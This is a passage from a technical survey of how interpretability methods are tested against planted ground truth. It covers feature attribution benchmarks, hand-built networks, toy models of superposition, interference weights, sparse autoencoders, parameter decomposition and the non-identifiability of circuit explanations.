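| Method | Linear: rank | Linear: distractors | Sparse: rank | Sparse: distractors | Interaction: rank | Interaction: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.52 | 24% | 0.53 | 40% |
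| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.51 | 41% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.40 | 45% | 0.43 | 53% |
| Input times gradient | 0.52 | 30% | 0.40 | 46% | 0.43 | 54% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.36 | 62% | 0.23 | 63% |

LIME's local models are linear, so it does well on the linear task and poorly on the others. On the interaction task, it gave 63% of its attribution to distractors, not much less than the 70% they would get if all 20 inputs had equal scores.

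The rank correlations understate how well the methods rank the relevant inputs. On the linear task, the reference gives all 15 distractors a score of exactly 0, but most methods give them small, unequal scores. A method that does this can reach a correlation of only 0.76, even if it ranks the five relevant inputs perfectly. On the sparse task, each class score depends on just two or three inputs. If the reference follows one class score, as on the linear task, the maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62, and AGOP-IxG and SHAP nearly reach it.

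More seriously, the labels do not determine the class scores inside the network. The softmax that converts scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the planted scores for two classes are x₁ and x₂. A network that computes scores of x₁ − x₂ and 0 gives the same probabilities. The reference for the first class credits only x₁, but a faithful attribution of this network's first score credits both inputs.

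The networks also learned more than the planted function. On the sparse and interaction tasks, they classified every training example correctly, including those with labels changed by noise, but only about 85% of fresh examples. Katakam attributes the whole gap to unavoidable noise in the labels. However, to memorise noisy labels, a network has to distinguish individual examples, and the distractors probably help it do so. Some of the attribution to distractors may therefore be faithful.

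AGOP-IxG can remove real effects. Suppose a network's slope for x₁ is always 1, while its slope for x₂ is 1 in 0.5% of examples and 0 in the rest. The second eigenvalue of M is then about 0.5% of the first, so the method discards its eigenvector. In the examples where both slopes are 1, the remaining gradient for x₂ is only about 0.5% of that for x₁. If x₂ is a distractor, this looks like an improvement in the benchmark, but it would hide a shortcut that the network uses on rare inputs.

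AGOP-IxG is a promising way to recover planted functions, and it took at most a tenth of a second per dataset, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. The results are weaker evidence that it describes networks faithfully. Katakam also used each of the five methods to rank the inputs of two real datasets, then removed the top-ranked inputs and retrained the networks. The methods differed very little in this test, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset.

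### Networks with weights set by hand

Some benchmarks rely on high accuracy as evidence that a network learned the planted features, although an earlier section explains why this isn't proof. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, for example, test accuracy of about 99% is the main evidence that the networks used the planted shapes. Setting the weights by hand removes the doubt because the researcher then knows how the network uses each input.

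Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network that finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. Its basic component detects a whole number. The expression

ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

is 1 for every whole number x above i and 0 for the others. Subtracting the detector for "above N" from the detector for "above N − 1" gives 1 only when x is exactly N. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a neuron with a bias of −2 combines them with an AND. Later layers count the pixels of each colour. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and the design ensures that all patch pixels matter equally and background pixels don't matter at all.

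A method passed if its F1 score, adapted for continuous values, was at least 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with all three values equal to 20, but failed with the usual black baseline. The true background colour works better because the formula multiplies each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is then exactly 0 for background pixels. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the right pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong. LIME scores groups of pixels, and whether it passed depended on the program that formed the groups.

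*AttributionLab* also tests a popular way of evaluating attributions without a planted answer, which is to change the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the output changes. The researchers added channels to the network that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They compared the ranking of methods from each version of this evaluation with the true ranking. With the extra channels, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for a test that gradually inserts pixels, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for one that deletes them.

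*XAI-Units* applies the idea to smaller pieces of behaviour, much as programmers test individual functions. It pairs seven kinds of tabular data with hand-built networks, and trains ordinary MLPs on the same data. On a weighted sum, nearly every method was exactly right for the hand-built network. When a value of 0 was meaningful, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling had a mean squared error of 0. Input times gradient had an error of 11.9, because multiplying by an input of 0 always gives 0, however much the input matters.

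The benchmark also exposed a fault in the popular library Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline. One of the benchmark's networks adds the same amount to every class score for certain inputs. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so DeepLIFT should give these inputs no credit. Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Fixing this reduced the error to 0. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test limited to trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

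### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

The main objection to these tests is that a method's performance on a hand-built network may not predict its performance on a trained one. Both papers acknowledge this, and *XAI-Units* contains evidence for it. In one task, some inputs cancel the effect of others. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
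| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

Shapley sampling is clearly the best method for the hand-built network but has no advantage over integrated gradients for the trained one. In the hand-built network, a cancelling input switches off a hidden neuron, so the neuron's gradient is 0 and neither input gets any credit. The researchers suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, some of which still have useful gradients. The errors for the trained networks are less certain because those networks didn't learn the task perfectly. Still, someone who chose a method from the hand-built results alone could easily be misled.

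Zhang and colleagues answer the objection by limiting what the test can prove. If a method is supposed to work for every network of a certain type, a single failure on a network of that type refutes the claim. Passing proves much less, because the method may still fail on other networks. The defence is good if the hand-built network belongs to the type. Exact colour detectors with weights chosen to recognise single whole numbers are legitimate ReLU networks, but training is unlikely to produce them, so a failure on one disproves a universal claim without showing that such failures are common.

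Hand-built networks are most useful for finding mechanisms that cause attribution errors, such as a bad baseline or a neuron that has switched off. Researchers can then check whether those mechanisms occur in trained networks.

### The dispute over correct attributions

Hand-set weights make it clear which inputs a network uses, but some researchers don't think a correct attribution has to match those inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* counts an input as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Others hold that an attribution should credit every input the model uses and no others. Their view includes the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of 0 for any input that never changes the output.

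The suppressor example from the section on weight images separates the two standards. Let x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n and x₃ = s, where the signal s and the noise n are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is s, and the model computes x₁ − x₂. The inputs related to the target are x₁ and x₃, while the inputs the model uses are x₁ and x₂. For an example with s = 3 and n = 1, the inputs are (4, 1, 3), and the scores with a baseline of 0 are:

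| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Only inputs related to the target | Exactly the inputs the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 4 | −1 | 0 | fails | passes |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | −1 | 0 | fails | passes |
| Interventional Shapley values | 4 | −1 | 0 | fails | passes |
| Weights multiplied by the input covariance | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes | fails |
| Observational Shapley values | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.67 | fails | fails |

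As in XAI-Bench, interventional Shapley values ignore correlations between inputs, while observational ones account for them. If we know that x₃ is 3, we know that the output will be 3, so observational values give x₃ the most credit even though the model doesn't use it. They also give the suppressor x₂ a little credit, because it helps us predict the output once we know x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that whether Shapley values credit suppressors may depend on the choice of v.

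Both sides agree that, in this example, shuffling the values of x₂ between examples raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 2. One side takes this as proof that x₂ matters to the model. *Theoretical Behavior* includes permutation importance, which is based on this kind of shuffling, among the methods that wrongly credit suppressors.

The case for requiring high-scoring features to be related to the label comes from how people use attributions. If an attribution method gives a high score to a mark on an X-ray, an engineer may conclude that the medical model has learned a shortcut and will fail at another hospital. But the model may be using the mark only to remove noise from the informative pixels, which improves its predictions. The engineer needs to know whether the mark predicts the disease in the data, and can't learn this from a score that only measures how much the model uses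 the mark.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and simulated applicants who changed their highest-scoring features to average values. Following the interventional scores reduced the predicted risk much more than following the observational ones, because the observational scores assigned credit to features that the model did not use, and changing those features can't lower an applicant's predicted risk.

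In their other example, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 planted genes than interventional scores did. Chen and colleagues also improved recovery by keeping the interventional scores and training a less sparse model, so the interventional scores' poorer recovery was partly due to the original model.

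A planted exclusive-or rule is a problem for the statistical standard. The two inputs together fully determine the label, but neither predicts it alone, so under a literal reading of the standard a method should credit neither. The shapes in the exclusive-or task of *XAI-TRIS* raise the same problem, which the paper avoids by also accepting inputs that are associated with the label "by construction".

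This exception is reasonable, but it relies on information that the data alone may not provide. An exclusive-or input and a suppressor are both unrelated to the label on their own and become informative once another input is known. But the exclusive-or input helps determine the label, while the suppressor only affects the measurement of another input. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression causally, as an association that appears when we condition on a common effect of two variables. It also argues that measuring the importance of one variable at a time is insufficient.

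In a planted-feature test, the researcher can make a separate answer key for each standard, one from the generator and one from experiments on the trained network, and report both scores. For *XAI-TRIS*, the researcher would change the background pixels and measure the effect on the network's output. Attribution to background pixels that affect the output would count as an error under the statistical standard only, and attribution to those that don't would count as an error under both.

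## Testing methods when features share neurons

Attribution methods score a network's inputs but do not examine its hidden layers. Hidden layers are harder to describe when a network is in superposition, because a single neuron does not correspond to a single feature. To test methods that describe hidden layers, researchers need small networks in which they know how the features overlap.

### The toy model of superposition

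The standard test case comes from Elhage and colleagues. Their generator produces n numbers, and each number is a planted feature. It is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to reproduce all n numbers after squeezing them into a hidden layer with only m dimensions:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer, and Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. Training minimises a weighted squared error,

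L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the researcher chooses the importance Iᵢ of each feature. A network that can't fit every feature will tend to give up the least important ones.

The matrix WᵀW shows what the network does with each feature. Entry i on the diagonal is the squared length of column i of W, which is about 1 if the network represents feature i and about 0 if the network ignores it. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of columns i and j of W, which is how much one unit of feature j adds to output i before the ReLU. Nonzero off-diagonal entries are interference.

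In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, in directions that overlapped. The same network without the ReLU never did this, because in a linear network the harm from interference always cancels the benefit of representing an extra feature.

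Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose the three columns of W have length 1 and point 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two is −½, so WᵀW is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Output 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Output 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

With b = 0, the network treats inputs with one, two and three active features very differently:

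| Input | WᵀWx | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If only one feature is active, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the output is exact. Two active features weaken each other, and three equally active features cancel completely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder could then distinguish the input from one with no active features. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together.

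Elhage and colleagues expect this triangle when the three features are equally important and equally sparse. But every input in which only one feature is active can also be reproduced by an arrangement that gives x₁ its own dimension and puts x₂ and x₃ at opposite ends of the other, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). If two of the three features are active, with random values between 0 and 1, the total squared error averages 1/9 for this arrangement and 1/8 for the triangle. The two arrangements therefore perform almost equally well on the task, although their WᵀW matrices are quite different. A researcher who wants to check a method against the true arrangement of features in the hidden layer has to read that arrangement from the trained W.

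### Real weights and interference weights

Interference is a problem when reading a network's weights as a description of what it learned. In the triangle, x₂ has a weight of −½ on output 1. This weight changes the output when both features are active, but the planted task is to copy each feature, which requires no connection between x₂ and output 1.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this problem at Anthropic with a more complicated planted rule. They chose a random matrix A and trained a small network to imitate a larger model, y = ReLU(Ax + v), where v is a constant −0.1. The small network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions:

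h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The product W_up W_down has 16,384 entries, one for each pair of input and output features. These are called virtual weights because the network never stores them separately. In A, the features form eight blocks of 16, and only 10% of the entries within each block are nonzero, which makes about 200 true connections. A product that passes through 16 dimensions has too few degrees of freedom to match A exactly, and as a result many of the other virtual weights are also nonzero.

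Olah and colleagues consider two ways of defining interference. The first compares each virtual weight with its ideal value, the one it would have without the narrow hidden layer. The second removes one virtual weight at a time and counts it as real if the loss rises by more than 0.0001, and as interference otherwise. In the triangle, removing an entry of −½ never increases the loss. For the input (1, 1, 0), for example, removing the weight from x₂ to output 1 raises that output from ½ to the correct value of 1. Removing a diagonal entry, however, loses a feature.

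Simpler tests are less reliable. One keeps only the large weights, but in the network that imitates A, real weights and interference overlap in size. Another trains a second network from a different random start and keeps only the weights that match in both. This worked well for a partly trained copying network, where the interference weights in the two runs were independent. But two runs can also produce the same arrangement of features, and then their interference matches too. Olah and colleagues had to choose A carefully to avoid this.

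They also tried substitutes for the loss test that take less compute, such as a weight's average effect on its target or how often it has any effect. These looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they preserved than by how many real weights they found, since the real weights they missed tended to matter little. This comparison used the loss test rather than A as the answer key. The two can disagree, because a small planted connection may change the loss by less than 0.0001.

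Neither definition is practical for a large model. A model with 10 million features has 100 trillion virtual weights, and the loss test has to remove each of them in turn. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary, but this problem doesn't depend on the details of their experiment.

### The word that never follows "IN"

A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), found interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on ordinary text. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder, an extra network that imitates a layer using more features, each rarely active. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

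Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the transformer correctly predicts "E". The largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the outputs favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the network usually outweigh it, so it does little damage.

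The note distinguishes a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, from its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The "utions" weight is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

As in the toy network, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was helpful. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, although for some features, such as one that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful. Effectiveness was a better guide, and it takes less computation to measure than helpfulness. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but below them harmful and helpful weights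 were mixed, so a cutoff high enough to remove every harmful weight would also remove many helpful ones. Even a strict selection of helpful weights contained more weights than the original transformer, which suggests that removing interference will not by itself make a network small enough to read.

This transformer has no planted matrix A, so the evidence for interference is the effect on the loss. That evidence is strong for "utions", because the connection doesn't help the network predict its training data.

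### Sparse autoencoders on planted directions

A researcher can't even define virtual weights without knowing which directions represent features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find these directions, and an experiment in 2022 tested this on synthetic activity. The experimenters drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and made each example by adding together a few of them with random strengths. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

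The autoencoder turns an example x into a list of activities c = ReLU(Mx + d) and reconstructs x as Dc, where each column of D is a learned direction of length 1. Training minimises

‖x − Dc‖² + α·Σ|cᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few directions. Neither term includes the planted directions, and the experimenters had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions.

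They scored recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes each planted direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction and averages the results. With as many learned directions as planted ones, recovery was close to perfect when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Recovery stayed high with up to eight times as many learned directions as planted ones, although larger autoencoders needed a larger α. When α was too small, the autoencoder reconstructed the data accurately but did not recover the directions.

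A researcher working on a real network can't use MMCS to choose α, because there are no planted directions to compare with. The experimenters proposed three substitutes: looking for neurons that never become active ("dead" neurons), finding a range of α over which the losses stay flat, and checking whether autoencoders of different sizes find the same directions. In the synthetic data, the largest settings that left no dead neurons fell within the range that gave the best recovery.

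The test favoured the method because the data really were sparse sums of directions, as a sparse autoencoder assumes, and no trained network was involved. There were also only two planted directions per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 per dimension, and most of the autoencoders they trained recovered few of the directions.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach decomposes the weights instead of the activity. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components of the same length. Three losses shape the components:

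- The components must add up to the original weights.
- For each batch of inputs, gradient attributions pick out the k most important components per input on average, and the network must give nearly the same outputs using only those.
- Each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the toy model of superposition. Their planted target was one component per feature, equal to W in that feature's column and 0 everywhere else. In the triangle, the component for x₁ is the matrix

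| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only x₁ is active, this component alone gives the same output as all of W. The three such components each have rank one and add up to W. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could not find them because it returns at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

The components APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short. The method was also fragile. It needed a good choice of k, and for five features in two dimensions Braun and colleagues had to change how they calculated the attributions.

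Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions with random tests. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A small network estimates the importance g of each piece for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. It trains the pieces so that the output stays the same despite these changes. A penalty on g pushes SPD to minimize the number of pieces it labels important.

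The table compares the two methods on the same kinds of toy network. The length ratio is the length of each recovered column divided by the length of the true one.

| Planted features | Method | MMCS | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 5 in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 40 in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 40 in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.01 |

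The MMCS values for two dimensions are weaker evidence than they look, because SPD used 20 pieces there and 20 random directions in a plane would score about 0.98. The length ratio is better evidence, since a piece that pointed the right way by luck would be unlikely to have the right length too. In ten dimensions, random directions rarely come close to a planted one, so both scores are informative.

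Bushnaq and colleagues also planted a structure on which APD failed, a matrix in the middle of the toy network that leaves its input unchanged. For five features in two dimensions, the correct decomposition has five pieces for W and two for the inserted matrix, which every input needs. SPD found these seven and left its other pieces near zero.

Random tests can still miss rare failures. If the output goes wrong only when 20 supposedly unimportant pieces all shrink by more than half, a random test will hit that combination about once in a million tries. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the combinations that damage the output most and train against those. They applied this version, called VPD, to a language model with 67 million parameters.

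Searching harder does not help a method find redundant mechanisms. If a network has two mechanisms that can each produce the right output, a method that rewards using few parts scores better by reporting only one. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) planted redundant mechanisms in a toy model and confirmed that decomposition missed many of them. The decomposition would still look complete judging by its losses, because the parts it reports reproduce the output.

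Olah and colleagues question whether mechanisms are additive. Suppose two features lie at opposite ends of one dimension and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles each feature. If that weight were split equally into one part per feature, each part would be a weight of 1, and neither part would double its feature. One can call the weight a single shared mechanism, but this is less natural when features share only some of their weights.

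### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The toy model of superposition stores features without computing anything new from them. To test APD on a network that computes, Braun and colleagues designed a task they called compressed computation. There are 100 inputs, mostly 0 and otherwise random values between −1 and 1, and the label for each is

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The network has only 50 hidden neurons. A fixed random matrix maps the 100 inputs to 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries this representation past the neurons and adds it to their output. The residual connection supplies the xᵢ in the label, so the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

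An obvious solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The expected squared error for an ignored input, when it is active, is

½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = 1/6

which averages to 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100 inputs. The trained network did better than this and spread each input's computation over several neurons. It therefore appeared to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues were careful not to use that term. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should, but could not settle the question.

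APD found one component for each of the 100 inputs, and Braun and colleagues counted this as recovery of the true mechanisms. SPD gave the same result for the weights into the neurons. For the weights out of the neurons, however, SPD found 50 pieces that nearly always acted together as one, where APD had found 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to its choice of k, but they say they were originally unsure which answer was correct. This half of the network therefore had no independently established answer to test the methods against.

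A more basic problem emerged when Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first presented at a workshop in 2025, examined the residual connection. If E is the random matrix, the residual connection returns EᵀEx. The columns of E are only nearly perpendicular, so this is slightly different from x. Writing the difference as Mx, where M = I − EᵀE, the neurons have to produce

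ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M mixes a little of every input into every label. With 1,000 dimensions, its off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size, so the mixing is easy to overlook.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on these labels and reproduced the original results. When they set M to 0, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. To test whether M was only helping training find a good solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with M and continued training it on labels without M. Its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries, up to about 0.03. The neurons also read and wrote mostly along the 50 or so leading directions of M.

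This is good evidence that the advantage came from the mixing term, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves show single runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network uses M. A hand-built solution derived from M performed better than the obvious one but did not match the trained network.

APD and SPD may still have described this network's weights correctly, since the network responded similarly to all 100 inputs. But their success no longer showed that they could separate 100 nonlinear functions computed by 50 neurons, which was the purpose of the test.

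### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the labels were exactly ReLU(x). With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50, as Bhagat and colleagues' results had suggested. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error.

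The change matters because higher powers penalise large errors more. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives almost the same sum of squares as an error of 0.7 on both (1 versus 0.98). The sums of fourth powers are 1 and 0.48, so a fourth-power loss strongly favours spreading the error across both features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the sharing by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by the mean error. A network that learns half the features perfectly and ignores the rest scores 1, and the network trained on squared error scored 0.999. Networks trained on higher powers of the error, from 2.5 to 8, scored between 0.028 and 0.046, so they handled all 100 features almost equally well.

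The researchers then worked out how the network trained on fourth powers does this. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights average 0.34 for neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the others. The output weights roughly invert the input weights, so they recover each feature from its own codeword. The arrangement resembles the shared sign codes in the Boolean networks of Adler and colleagues.

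An intervention supported this account. The researchers took the activity that one feature produced in its codeword and moved it to the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length. In every case, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained one, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features. Some details remain unexplained, including why the weights within codewords vary. The network also consistently makes its outputs too small, which limits interference with inactive features.

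Knowing the task was not enough to predict which of these solutions a network would learn. The inputs, desired outputs and number of neurons were the same for both losses, but one network dedicated its neurons to half the features and the other shared them among all 100. In the earlier version, a small side effect of the architecture also changed the solution.

*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a similar surprise. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of Boolean inputs, so that each result can be read as a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, when only a few inputs are on at once. A theoretical solution connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs. The trained network instead connected every neuron to every input, and each weight took one of two values, one positive and one negative.

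For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights. If the two values are 0.1 and −0.15, the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off, the groups respond as follows:

| x₁, x₂ | Both positive (A) | Only x₁ positive (B) | Only x₂ positive (C) | Both negative (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
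| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4A − 4B − 4C + 4D is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it computes AND. Other combinations of the same four groups compute any other rule for two inputs, such as exclusive-or. Finding a readable AND in this layer therefore does not show that training put it there. When the first layer kept its random starting weights and only the output weights were trained, the loss was worse only by a constant factor.

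Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test APD, SPD and other methods. Braun and colleagues designed the original network for the same purpose. The answer key will have to come from the particular network being tested, because the task, architecture and loss do not determine which neurons a feature uses. A network built from artificial codewords used different neurons for each feature than the trained network did, yet its loss was only 1.12 times as high.

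## Several explanations of one small network

Taking the answer key from the trained network assumes that the network has one correct explanation. Researchers have checked this assumption on networks with only two inputs, and it often fails even there. A planted rule determines the output for every input, but not the algorithm, which is the series of intermediate steps between input and output.

### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

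Exclusive-or can be written with AND, OR and NOT in at least two ways. One formula, called the subtraction formula here, starts with the inputs where at least one value is 1 and removes the case where both are:

x₁ XOR x₂ = (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

The two-case formula lists the two ways in which exactly one value can be 1:

x₁ XOR x₂ = (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

Kang's exclusive-or network, described earlier, follows the subtraction formula. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) follows the two-case formula. If we add the two networks together, we get a network with four hidden neurons:

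ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| x₁, x₂ | Neuron 1: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Neuron 2: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Neuron 3: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Neuron 4: ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we read any output above ½ as 1, the network computes exclusive-or. It still does so if we delete either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3 and 4. Of the 16 ways to keep or delete the four neurons, six give the right answer on every input.

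Someone who finds only neurons 1 and 2 will conclude that the network uses the subtraction formula, and someone who finds only neurons 3 and 4 will conclude that it uses the two-case formula. An explanation is non-identifiable if several candidates meet the chosen criteria equally well. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value.

### Counting every explanation

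In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies from mechanistic interpretability, which is the search for human-readable algorithms inside networks.

One strategy is to find the part of the network that computes the answer and then interpret it. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections, with everything else deleted. Its circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's, and a circuit is perfect if this error is 0. All six working subsets of the four-neuron network are perfect circuits.

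To interpret a circuit, the researcher assigns a logic gate to each neuron and decides which activity levels count as true. The mapping is consistent if each neuron's truth value always matches what its gate gives for the truth values it receives. In the circuit of neurons 1 and 2, for example, if any activity above 0 counts as true, neuron 1 is an OR and neuron 2 is an AND, and the mapping is consistent. If neuron 1 counted as true only at an activity of 2, both neurons would be false for (0, 0) and for (0, 1). These inputs need different outputs, so no output gate would work.

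Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one network trained on exclusive-or, a function with four possible inputs. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, which gives more than 45,000 complete explanations in total.

The circuit of neurons 1 and 2 can be interpreted in several ways. Neuron 2 is active only when neuron 1 is also active, so no input shows what the output gate does when only neuron 2 is active. The gate could be "neuron 1 AND NOT neuron 2" or "neuron 1 XOR neuron 2". If high activity may also stand for false, each neuron can be read in two ways, and the circuit has eight consistent interpretations. Larger circuits allow more interpretations because they have more neurons to relabel and more combinations that never occur.

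The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that could carry out its steps. It relies on interchange interventions, which fix a variable to the value it would take for a different input (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Suppose we think neuron 2 in Kang's two-neuron network computes x₁ AND x₂. We run the network on (1, 1) but set neuron 2 to 0, its activity for (0, 1). Neuron 1 stays at 2, so the output is 2, which we read as 1. In the subtraction formula, changing the AND from 1 to 0 while leaving the OR at 1 also gives 1, so the network and the formula agree.

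Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on their network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which place an algorithm's steps in the network with 100% accuracy and no unnecessary neurons. Neither strategy therefore gave a unique answer, and the choice of algorithm wasn't unique either.

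The number of explanations grew with the width of the hidden layers and fell when one network had to learn several logic gates. It probably fell because a network with more to compute leaves fewer of its parts unused.

The network's width also limits such a search. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. With four neurons in each hidden layer, there are 28 connections and about 268 million ways. For a network trained on MNIST, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last layers, where they found 3,209 circuits.

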